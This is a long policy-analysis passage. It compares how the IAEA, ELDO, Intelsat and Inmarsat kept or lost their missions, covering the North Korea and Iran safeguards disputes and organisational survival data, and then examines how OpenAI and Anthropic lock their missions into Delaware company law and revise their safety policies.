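The IAEA's members changed what their agency does mostly by signing other treaties, whereas ESA's members did it by reading an old phrase more broadly. Articles II and III of the IAEA's statute still have their 1956 wording, but these outside agreements have made inspection the agency's largest task. They gave inspectors far more to look at but hardly any more power over a government that refuses to let them in.

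### The plan for a fuel supplier

The statute's drafters put the promotion of atomic energy first in Article II and tied safeguards mainly to what the agency supplied. Article III.A.5 authorises safeguards on materials, equipment and information that the agency provides, and on anything else only if the states concerned ask. A country that wanted uranium for a reactor would apply to the agency, promise not to use it for any military purpose and accept inspections. Inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" they needed to account for the material. If the country cheated, the agency could take back what it had supplied.

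President Dwight Eisenhower, who proposed the agency to the United Nations in December 1953, also hoped it would shrink weapons stockpiles (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957, *Atoms for Peace*). Governments would hand over fissionable material for civilian use and have less left for bombs. But in May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it did not intend the proposal as a way to control atomic weapons.

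Bechhoefer had worked on the negotiations as an American official. He and Stein expected the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union to need no help from the agency in the foreseeable future, and most other members to receive more than they gave. The plan therefore depended on the generosity of a few governments, and the statute gave them little reason to be generous. Article IX let members offer whatever quantities of material "they deem advisable", including none, and a member that did offer material had no right to choose the project that would use it.

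In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States and other suppliers mostly chose instead to sell fuel directly to countries they wanted as allies and set their own conditions. Uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than many people had expected, so buyers had less need of a common store. Supplying fuel is still a small part of the agency's work. Since 2019 the agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that cannot buy it elsewhere.

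### Inspections by separate agreement

Suppliers that sold directly to customers wanted inspectors to check that those customers were not making bombs, and Article III.A.5 let them ask the agency to do it. In the 1960s the agency wrote standard rules for these inspections, but it could not impose them. A rule becomes legally binding only when a safeguards agreement that includes it comes into force (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

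The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, turned these occasional requests into a general duty. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, not just particular shipments.

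None of this required an amendment to the statute. A state that signs a comprehensive agreement still requests safeguards under Article III.A.5, but another treaty now obliges it to do so. Article III.B.1, written twelve years before the NPT, also left room for such a treaty by directing the agency to act in conformity with international agreements made under the United Nations' disarmament policies.

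The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT but did not put themselves under the same inspections as states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only through voluntary offers, at facilities they choose to list, and can withdraw material from them.

The comprehensive agreements had a serious gap, because inspectors spent nearly all their time checking what governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which the agency's inspectors regularly visited.

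In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can add to their safeguards agreements, though the board cannot make them sign it. The protocol gives inspectors information about more activities, such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing, and access to more places at short notice.

The board had the same difficulty with a smaller change. In 2005 it decided that the simplified rules for states with little or no nuclear material were a weakness and approved a stricter text. Nearly twenty years later, 15 states still had the old text, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about those states.

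### How far the agreements reach

The IAEA reported that 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force by 30 June 2025, and that 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Guinea and Somalia brought both into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026), a speech by EU diplomats to the IAEA's board. That should bring the totals to at least 193 and 146.

These numbers overstate what the agency can vouch for. Its conclusions for 2024 depended heavily on which agreements a state had accepted.

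| Agreements in force | States | What the agency concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 137 | 75 states: all nuclear material was in peaceful use. 61 states: declared material was. 1 state: no conclusion |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | 31 states: declared material was in peaceful use. 14 states: no conclusion |
| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered were in peaceful use |
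| Voluntary offers (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material at selected facilities was in peaceful use, or the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allows |

The agency could rule out a secret programme like Iraq's in only 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, or about 41%. For another 92, it could confirm only that the material it knew about was where it should be, which doesn't mean those states are hiding anything. The agency was still reviewing the evidence for 61 of them, and the other 31 had not given it the extra access.

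### Has inspection crowded out promotion?

On 29 July 2026, the statute's 69th anniversary, Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) accused the agency of a "hyperfocus on safeguards". It argued that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards, leaves technical cooperation to depend on extra contributions, and has strayed from the mission in Article II. Developing countries have complained about this balance for decades. In 1954, before the agency existed, Burma and India objected that the countries drafting the statute had left out Asia and Latin America, as Bechhoefer and Stein recorded.

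Iran's figure is wrong, though by less than it first appears. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives verification €171.4 million of the €436.1 million regular budget for running the agency in 2026, or 39%. The three programmes closest to promotion, which cover nuclear power and science, nuclear techniques for development, and the management of technical cooperation, receive a total of €127.3 million, or 29%. Safety and security take 10%, and administration takes the rest. If administration is left out, verification's share rises to just over 50%, so Iran could say that most of the agency's programme spending goes to verification.

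Safeguards' share of the budget does not seem to have changed recently. They also made up 39% of the budget request for 2024 and 2025, according to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

Iran has a better point about technical cooperation. The agency expects €129.1 million for these projects in 2026, all from outside the regular budget and most of it voluntary. With that money added to the three promotional programmes, promotion gets €256.4 million, well above verification's €171.4 million, although verification receives voluntary money too. So promotion is not short of money compared with inspection, but its funding is less secure. Voluntary funding also gives rich members more influence over the agency's priorities. Some governments have held down the regular budget while paying extra for programmes they considered vital, according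 to nuclear-news.

The agency does not seem to have replied to Iran directly. Its budget, published a year earlier, repeats the promotional half of Article II almost word for word and classes more than 72% of regular projects as helping members towards the UN's development goals. That figure is weak evidence, since the agency labels its own projects. The European Union offered a better defence in its June 2026 speech to the board, arguing that safeguards help create the conditions for peaceful nuclear cooperation. Few governments would let their companies sell a reactor to a country that nobody could inspect.

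Iran also had reason to want fewer inspections. By July 2026 the IAEA's board had twice found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

### What the board can do about a violation

Under Article XII.C of the statute, inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the board. If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and "shall report" the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The board decides by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto.

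The agency's own penalties are mild. The board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference can suspend a state's membership rights. These penalties would have hurt a country that relied on the agency for its uranium, as the drafters expected many would. But North Korea fuelled its main reactor with its own uranium and Iran built its own centrifuges, so the agency had little to take back.

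The agency depends on the Security Council for anything stronger. The council can order sanctions that bind every UN member and can authorise force. Its five permanent members, each of which can veto its decisions, are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear site, and chemical analysis pointed to several rounds of separation, so North Korea might have had much more plutonium than it admitted.

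To find out how much, the agency wanted to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea kept nuclear waste. In February 1993 it asked for a special inspection, which comprehensive agreements allow when ordinary visits leave questions open. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. On 12 March it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal.

The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and to honour its safeguards agreement, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, and claimed a "unique status" under which it would admit inspectors only on its own terms. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting the agency set aside the rods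 that would have shown how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June the board cut off all technical assistance except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

After North Korea left the IAEA, it and the agency disagreed about which obligations it still had. Article XVIII of the IAEA's statute, which sets out a departing member's remaining obligations, does not mention safeguards agreements. The agency argued that North Korea's safeguards agreement was a separate treaty that would last as long as North Korea belonged to the NPT, so leaving the IAEA did not affect it. North Korea replied that it no longer had any duty to admit inspectors.

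The agency had the stronger legal case, but it did not get its special inspection. The United States ended the immediate crisis in October 1994 by promising oil and two new reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. Agency inspectors returned to monitor the freeze, but they still could not establish what had happened before 1992.

The bargain broke down in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT almost immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The other parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

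Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the legal device by putting the duty to accept inspections in a separate agreement that still binds a state after it leaves the inspectorate. That would help the other members argue that a state refusing inspections was breaking the law, but it would not get inspectors into a data centre.

### Iran before the 2025 attacks

The board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after Iran had hidden enrichment work from inspectors for years. It reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This is the best example of the procedure working as the drafters intended, and it was possible because none of the five permanent members vetoed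 the resolutions.

But the agency lost access as a result. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol provisionally since December 2003 without ratifying it, and stopped in the month the board reported the country. A 2015 agreement with six major powers suspended the sanctions, and Iran began applying the protocol again under it. Iran stopped again in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States abandoned the agreement.

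In February 2021, Iran also stopped applying a rule that obliges governments to send the agency design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. The older version allowed them to wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The agency regards the newer rule as binding. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the director general, Iran is the only state not applying it among those with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement.

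On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Article XII.C required the board to report this to the Security Council, but the statute sets no deadline. The four governments behind the resolution chose to wait to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The board reported the case in September 2026, fifteen months after its finding.

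### Iran since the attacks

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped all inspections in Iran. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that this was the first complete halt since Iran's safeguards agreement came into force in 1974 (IAEA, 2025). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

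Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on steps for resuming inspections. By mid-November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to another IAEA statement (2025). On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report before each quarterly meeting on Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges, and on its compliance with the Security Council's resolutions. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day, withdrawing some of the inspectors' access in response to pressure from the board, as it had in 2006.

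The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the months before the June board meeting, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the agency judged that 13 of them were undamaged after the June 2025 attacks. Three of the 13 are reactor units at Bushehr, so the agency could not get into ten undamaged facilities, in addition to the damaged ones.

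Iran's uranium stockpile shows how much inspectors can learn, and how quickly that knowledge goes out of date. On the day the bombing started, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. Since then it has been unable to say how much is left or where it is. Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Agency guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but by November 2026 inspectors had missed seventeen months of them.

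The agency knows even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing stopped them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. The agency has had to use commercial satellite images, which in early 2026 showed vehicles regularly passing the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium.

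An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the board's finding of June 2025, which came the day before the first one, but they are a more reasonable explanation for what happened afterwards. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. It also raised concerns about whether the agency's information would stay confidential. An accurate list of the uranium's locations would be very useful to anyone planning another strike.

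The board holds that none of this releases Iran from its obligations. Its resolution of 10 June 2026, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), stressed that Iran could not amend or suspend the agreement on its own. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board in November that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran may well be breaking its agreement and also have good reason to fear the consequences of keeping it. The safeguards system has no good way to address that fear, because it can't protect a state that cooperates from attack.

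On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. One member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

Russia and China had lost by twenty votes at the IAEA's board, but they had vetoes in the Security Council. On 17 September they used them to block an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Eleven members had voted for it. Western governments consider that the old sanctions came back into force in 2025, whereas Russia argues that the council's authority over the matter expired that October. When the council met in October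 2026 to discuss the board's report, Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. When the IAEA's board met again in November, Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter.

### Why inspection grew and enforcement did not

The agency's inspection work grew under an unchanged statute because powerful members wanted it to. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little in 1968, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the inspections they designed applied mainly to other countries. Many smaller states also wanted to know what their neighbours were doing. If the two superpowers had been indifferent, the agency would probably have done far less inspection, even though the statute's phrase "at the request of a State" would have permitted just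 as much.

Separate agreements also suited this kind of growth better than an amendment would have. Each Additional Protocol gives inspectors more access in one country as soon as it comes into force, whatever other countries do. The board approved the protocol in 1997, and 144 states had one in force by mid-2025. The 1999 amendment to enlarge the board has still not taken effect.

But this method works only with states that agree to it, so it can't be used to enforce compliance on those that refuse. The agency could gain the power to compel a state only if the Security Council's permanent members gave up their veto in such cases, which would require a UN Charter amendment that all five ratified. All five now belong to the NPT, which requires other countries to accept inspections that the five can avoid. They have little reason to give up a veto that protects them and their allies. The countries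 with the leading AI companies would be in a similar position under an AI treaty. They might willingly let an inspectorate take on more work if most of its inspections were in other countries.

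## Treaty organisations that ended or became companies

CERN, ITER, the IAEA and ESA are all still running, so comparing them cannot show how often a treaty fails to protect a mission. People propose them as models for AI because they are well known, and they are well known partly because they have lasted. If organisations that closed had equally strict mission clauses, those clauses may not explain why these four survived. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, found the same bias in political science. Scholars have written a great deal about why NATO outlived the Cold War but have rarely compared it with alliances that did not. She argues that this has led them to overestimate how robust international organisations are.

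### How many have died

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni collected data on 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2006. Each had a written charter, at least three member states and its own secretariat or staff. By 2016, when her data end, 216 of them, about two fifths, had ceased to exist. She counts an organisation as dead if its treaty expired, its members dissolved it, another organisation replaced or absorbed it, or it fell into disuse for about ten years.

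The two-fifths figure overstates how often the work itself stops. In an earlier version of the dataset, which records 218 deaths, successors replaced 61 organisations and another 40 ended in mergers. Members dissolved 58, let 48 lapse and allowed only four treaties to expire. In these last three groups, about a fifth of all the organisations, members ended the project without formally handing it to anyone else.

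Most of the organisations that ended did so early, at an average age of 23. The number that ended rose sharply around the two world wars and again after the Cold War. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. Organisations with many members were less likely to end, though success may attract members as well as result from having them. The risk of ending levelled off once an organisation was about fifty years old.

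CERN and the IAEA have passed that age, and both do largely technical work. An AI treaty body founded by a few rival powers mainly for their security would be new and small, and it would have a security mandate, the kind with the worst record.

Larger organisations have also died less often. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, used a different list of 534 organisations. They called an organisation "major" if at least half the world's states had joined it, if it had strong powers such as a court, or if it employed at least 50 people. Of the 153 major organisations, 16 had died (10%), compared with 124 of the 381 minor ones (33%). Only one of the 49 with at least 300 staff had died. These rates are lower partly because the list does not count an organisation as dead if it continued under another name or inside another body.

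CERN, ITER, the IAEA and ESA each employ more than 300 people, so their survival is roughly what one would expect from their size, regardless of their mission clauses. Very few organisations that start with fewer than 50 staff ever grow past 50, so size is not only a result of surviving.

Some of the recorded endings are doubtful. The list gives 1992 as the end of Euratom, which is still ITER's host. It also includes a commission on pollution in the river Moselle that still has a working secretariat in Trier. Dijkstra and Debre noted both problems, added five cases that the list had missed, and concluded that between one and two dozen major organisations have ended.

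### Organisations that meet but achieve little

An organisation can keep its charter, its offices and its annual meeting while making no progress on its mission. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls such organisations zombies. She classified 70 economic organisations year by year from 1948 to 2013. All of them aimed at free trade among their members.

An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as a standard model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. It counted as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive. About 52% of the yearly observations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These are not shares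 of the 70 organisations, because an organisation could move between groups.

The trade test is crude because a quarrel between two governments can depress trade even when the secretariat works well, and trade can reach the predicted level without the secretariat's help. The result also covers only economic organisations, so the 38% zombie share may not apply to laboratories or inspectorates.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be active if their staff could act independently of the members and if the secretariat was in a city where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown, Sierra Leone. A mission may therefore depend on staff independence and the secretariat's location, which a mission clause would not normally cover.

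The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, shows how much these counts depend on definitions. Gray classifies it as a "zombie" from 1994, with a revival by 2013. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead from 2007 because its full membership stopped meeting, though its secretariat still exists.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that an organisation that keeps meeting through a stagnant period can preserve its legal authority and experience until governments want to use it again. This seems right for a trade body, but a stagnant AI inspectorate would be more dangerous because the public might believe it was still carrying out inspections.

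### The European Launcher Development Organisation

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) is a useful comparison because many of the same governments founded it at about the same time as ESRO, the research body it later merged with to form ESA. ELDO began with Blue Streak, a missile that the British government cancelled in April 1960, when its development was almost complete. Britain proposed using it as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. The launcher was to place one ton in low Earth orbit, according to Darling, in *ELDO (European Launcher Development Organisation)*.

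The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) started work in 1962 and formally existed from 1964. Its members were Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Australia, which had a launch site at Woomera. ELDO aimed to give Europe its own access to space and, later, to the geostationary orbit that communications satellites use, in a market the United States controlled. According to *Europa 2 (1971)*, an account by the French space agency CNES, Britain built the first stage of the rocket, France the second and Germany the third.

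Each ELDO government placed the contracts for its own rocket stage, and the organisation's small secretariat had little authority over the companies. ITER's members also build separate parts of one machine, but ITER has a large central staff to assemble them.

By 1966 the estimated cost had more than doubled from the original figure of about £70 million. Britain, which was paying about 39%, threatened to leave over the cost, and the other members kept it in by cutting its share to 27%. In April 1968 Britain announced that it would pay nothing beyond what it had already promised.

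ELDO never put a satellite into orbit because its rocket, Europa, kept failing. Britain's first stage worked well in early tests, but both flights with a live French second stage failed in 1967. Three attempts to reach orbit followed between 1968 and 1970. The German third stage failed on the first two. On the last, the cover over the satellite did not come off, which left the rocket too heavy to reach orbit. The first Europa 2, launched from Kourou in French Guiana on 5 November 1971, broke up about two and a half minutes into its flight.

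In December 1972 European ministers agreed to form a single space agency, and the following April ELDO cancelled Europa 2. ELDO's exact end date is hard to determine. Science Museum Group's *European Launcher Development Organisation* dates ELDO's merger with ESRO to 1974, and ESA began work in 1975. But ELDO's treaty ended only when the ESA convention came into force in October 1980, several years after the organisation's work had stopped.

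Europe eventually got its own launcher. France proposed a new rocket, Ariane, and paid for most of it. Its first flight, in December 1979, was successful. CNES credits the Europa rockets with laying the foundations for Ariane.

So a mission can survive the closure of its organisation if at least one capable government still wants the result. But closure reopens the mission's wording to negotiation. When the members merged ELDO and ESRO, they kept ESRO's commitment to exclusively peaceful purposes, though they could have dropped it without any amendment by leaving it out of the new treaty.

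### How Intelsat became a company

Intelsat, which some writers propose as a model for an AI organisation, succeeded in building a satellite network that carried telephone calls and television around the world. Its members then turned it into a company.

Governments set up INTELSAT in 1964 under a temporary agreement and signed a permanent treaty on 20 August 1971. They based the organisation on a United Nations resolution that satellite communications should be available to all nations on a global and non-discriminatory basis. The preamble to the original *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) also provided for states to invest in the system and share in its design, operation and ownership. In practice, the investors were governments or the telecommunications bodies they chose.

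By the 1990s Intelsat faced competition from undersea fibre-optic cables and private satellite companies. The preamble to the amended treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), gives this competition as the reason for transferring the satellites to a company. In March 2000 the United States enacted a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised.

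The members had to change both the treaty and a separate operating agreement between the investors. The US Department of State's *Amendments of the Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (2006) lists the acceptances used to count the total at each date, and the department's *Amendment of Article 23 of the Operating Agreement* (2006) gives the dates for the operating agreement.

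| Date | Step | States that had accepted the treaty amendment |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | The member states' assembly decides to create a private company under an intergovernmental supervisor | None |
| 10 November 2000 | The investors approve the change to the operating agreement | None |
| 17 November 2000 | The assembly approves the treaty amendment | None |
| 18 July 2001 | Intelsat transfers its satellites to Intelsat, Ltd., a company in Bermuda | 11 |
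| 30 November 2004 | The treaty amendment takes effect | 97 |
| 12 December 2004 | The change to the operating agreement takes effect | 97 |

The amendment needed acceptance from either two thirds of the member states, together holding at least two thirds of the investment shares, or 85% of the states regardless of their shares. Zimbabwe's acceptance on 1 September 2004, the 96th, seems to have been the last one needed, because the amendment took effect ninety days later. It then bound all 148 parties, including 51 that had not accepted it. Of those 51, 48 still had not accepted it by October 2006, including Russia, Iran and South Africa.

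Intelsat's members transferred the satellites before the amendment took effect. Only 11 states had accepted it by July 2001, so most of the parliaments that considered it were asked to approve a transfer that had already happened, and a refusal was unlikely to reverse it. The IAEA, by contrast, has kept its board at 35 seats for 27 years while it waits for enough states to accept an amendment enlarging it. Amendment rules protect a mission only if members satisfy them before making the change.

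### What the members kept

The amended treaty left a small supervisory body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), based in Washington. ITSO's main purpose is to make sure the company keeps three promises, which the treaty calls the Core Principles. The company must maintain global coverage and connections, serve "lifeline" customers, mostly in poor countries that depended on Intelsat, and give every customer fair and equal access to its system.

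A treaty between states does not directly bind a private company, so ITSO and the company signed a contract, the Public Services Agreement, to make the promises enforceable. ITSO's director general monitors the company and can take it to arbitration on terms set by the member states. The treaty's definition of the company includes its successors, so that a buyer takes on the duties along with the satellites.

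The members also kept some control over the satellites' orbital positions. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, and a state has to register that position and the satellite's radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union. The members transferred their registrations to selected states, principally the United States, which authorise the company to use them. If a state holding these registrations leaves ITSO, it remains bound by the treaty's rules until another member takes them over. This is a stronger safeguard than a promise in a contract, because the company's satellites are of little use without the positions and frequencies.

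In March 2007 the members approved an amendment to protect these positions. If the company gives up the frequencies, misuses them or declares bankruptcy, the states that hold them may authorise only users that have signed a public services agreement. ITSO records that the amendment took effect on 16 January 2017, almost ten years later.

### The duties after three sales and a bankruptcy

Private equity firms bought Intelsat in 2005, and another bought control of it in 2008. Intelsat sold shares to the public in 2013. In May 2020 it filed for bankruptcy in the United States with debts of roughly $15 billion, and it emerged in February 2022 under the control of its former creditors. When Intelsat filed, the amendment on bankruptcy had been in force for just over three years. The members had approved the amendment in 2007, but it would not have protected them if Intelsat had failed in 2016.

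In July 2025 the Luxembourg satellite operator SES bought Intelsat. ITSO (2026) lists 149 member states and describes its task as ensuring that SES meets the same public-service duties. The three Core Principles have therefore survived several changes of owner and a bankruptcy with their wording intact.

It is harder to tell how much they achieve. The treaty requires ITSO to supervise access to the system "when space segment capacity is available on a commercial basis", which gives the company room to refuse customers who cannot pay a commercial price. ITSO has no power to fine the company. For its first twelve years, ITSO was funded by money it had kept from the old organisation, but since 2013 the treaty has required it to get its funding from the company it supervises, through the Public Services Agreement. Its members pay nothing. Dijkstra and Debre describe ITSO as having fewer than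 a dozen staff.

ITSO's members decided after the first years of privatisation that the duties were as important as they had been in 2001, but an organisation that exists only to supervise those duties is unlikely to conclude that they are unnecessary. Cables and rival satellite networks now reach many of the places that once depended on Intelsat, and a satellite company has commercial reasons to sell to as many countries as it can. Continued service is therefore weak evidence that the treaty is working. Strong evidence would require a case in which SES wanted to stop serving an unprofitable country and ITSO prevented it.

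Part of Intelsat's original mission has survived. Customers still have a right to fair access, but governments no longer own the network or decide what it should build. They can complain about the service and, in some circumstances, control who uses the orbital positions. Dijkstra and Debre are understandably inconsistent about Intelsat, listing it in one place as an organisation that died through privatisation and in another as one that continued in a different form.

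### Inmarsat and the narrower promise

Inmarsat made the same change two years earlier. Governments had created it in the 1970s to provide satellite communications for ships, including distress calls. Its assembly approved the amended treaty in April 1998, and a private company took over the satellites on 15 April 1999. As with Intelsat, the amendment came into force only after the transfer, on 31 July 2001.

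The supervisory body, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) in London, mainly checks that Inmarsat provides the satellite links for the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which ships use to call for help. The company has since passed through private equity ownership, a stock market listing and a second private buyout, and the American company Viasat bought it in 2023. The distress service has continued throughout. IMSO now also oversees a competitor, Iridium, which the United Nations' shipping agency approved as a second provider in 2018.

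IMSO's task is probably easier to enforce than ITSO's, because an outsider can test whether a distress call gets through, while people can disagree about what counts as "fair and equal" access. International shipping rules also require many ships to carry distress equipment, so the company has paying customers for the service it promised to maintain. Governments that register those ships also have a continuing reason to care whether the service works. Similarly, an AI company that took over a treaty body's work could more reliably keep a promise to run a specified test before each release than a general promise to be safe, especially if its customers could not lawfully use a model that had not been through the test.

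## How OpenAI and Anthropic lock their missions into company law

Intelsat's members used a contract and a small supervisory body to hold a private company to a public mission. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar methods, but they rely on American company and charity law instead of a treaty. Both are registered in Delaware, so Delaware law governs how they can change their charters.

### The legal tools

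A Delaware company states its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. By default, the directors propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, which can take days if a few people hold most of the votes. Founders who want the purpose to last can require other people's consent to changes, or give people the right to take the company to court.

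One way to lock in a company's mission is to put a charity in charge. The charity holds the shares that choose the company's directors, and the charity's own directors owe their duties to its purpose, because it has no shareholders. If they neglect that purpose, the state attorney general can go to court. The attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

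A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. Directors of an ordinary company can spend money on safety if they think it will pay off in the long run. The public benefit form lets directors spend the money even when it won't pay off, and protects them from shareholders who object. It does much less to compel that spending, because a court will accept the directors' balance if they were informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

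Only shareholders, not users or the general public, can sue to enforce this duty. Section 367 of Delaware's company law requires plaintiffs to hold a combined stake of at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprinted Reuters report, gave Anthropic an expected value of $1.5 trillion at its listing. At that value, 2% of the shares would be worth $30 billion, so listing lowers the stake plaintiffs need to $2 million.

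A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 a majority has been enough unless the company's certificate sets a higher threshold. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's public benefit status a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of it. The comparison is doubtful because OpenAI's operating company has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and it has the foundation above it as well.

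Companies can also create special classes of shares that carry voting rights but no financial rights, and give them to people with no financial stake in how they vote. The certificate of incorporation can let such a class choose directors or veto particular changes. It can also require a supermajority for amendments. If an amendment needs 85% of the voting power, holders of just over 15% can block it.

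Finally, a company can sign an agreement with a state attorney general. OpenAI did this because it needed California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. A company that has never been a charity has less reason to sign one, and Anthropic is not known to have done so.

### Safety policies that a board can rewrite

None of these tools protects a company's voluntary safety policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards the company intends to apply before it trains or releases a powerful model. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies are much more detailed than the mission clauses, but the companies can change them without asking shareholders or an attorney general.

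Both companies have done so. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its framework that allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. It also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. A later version dropped the firm commitment, according to *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article dates the change to 2025, but Anthropic made it in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the company would not help anyone by stopping training.

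Kaplan has a point, since a developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful rivals. Anthropic still seems to hold this view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. But Anthropic could have foreseen its rivals' behaviour just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. Outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can withdraw once it becomes hard to keep.

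A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it, but they may still change it if they publish the new text and their reasons.

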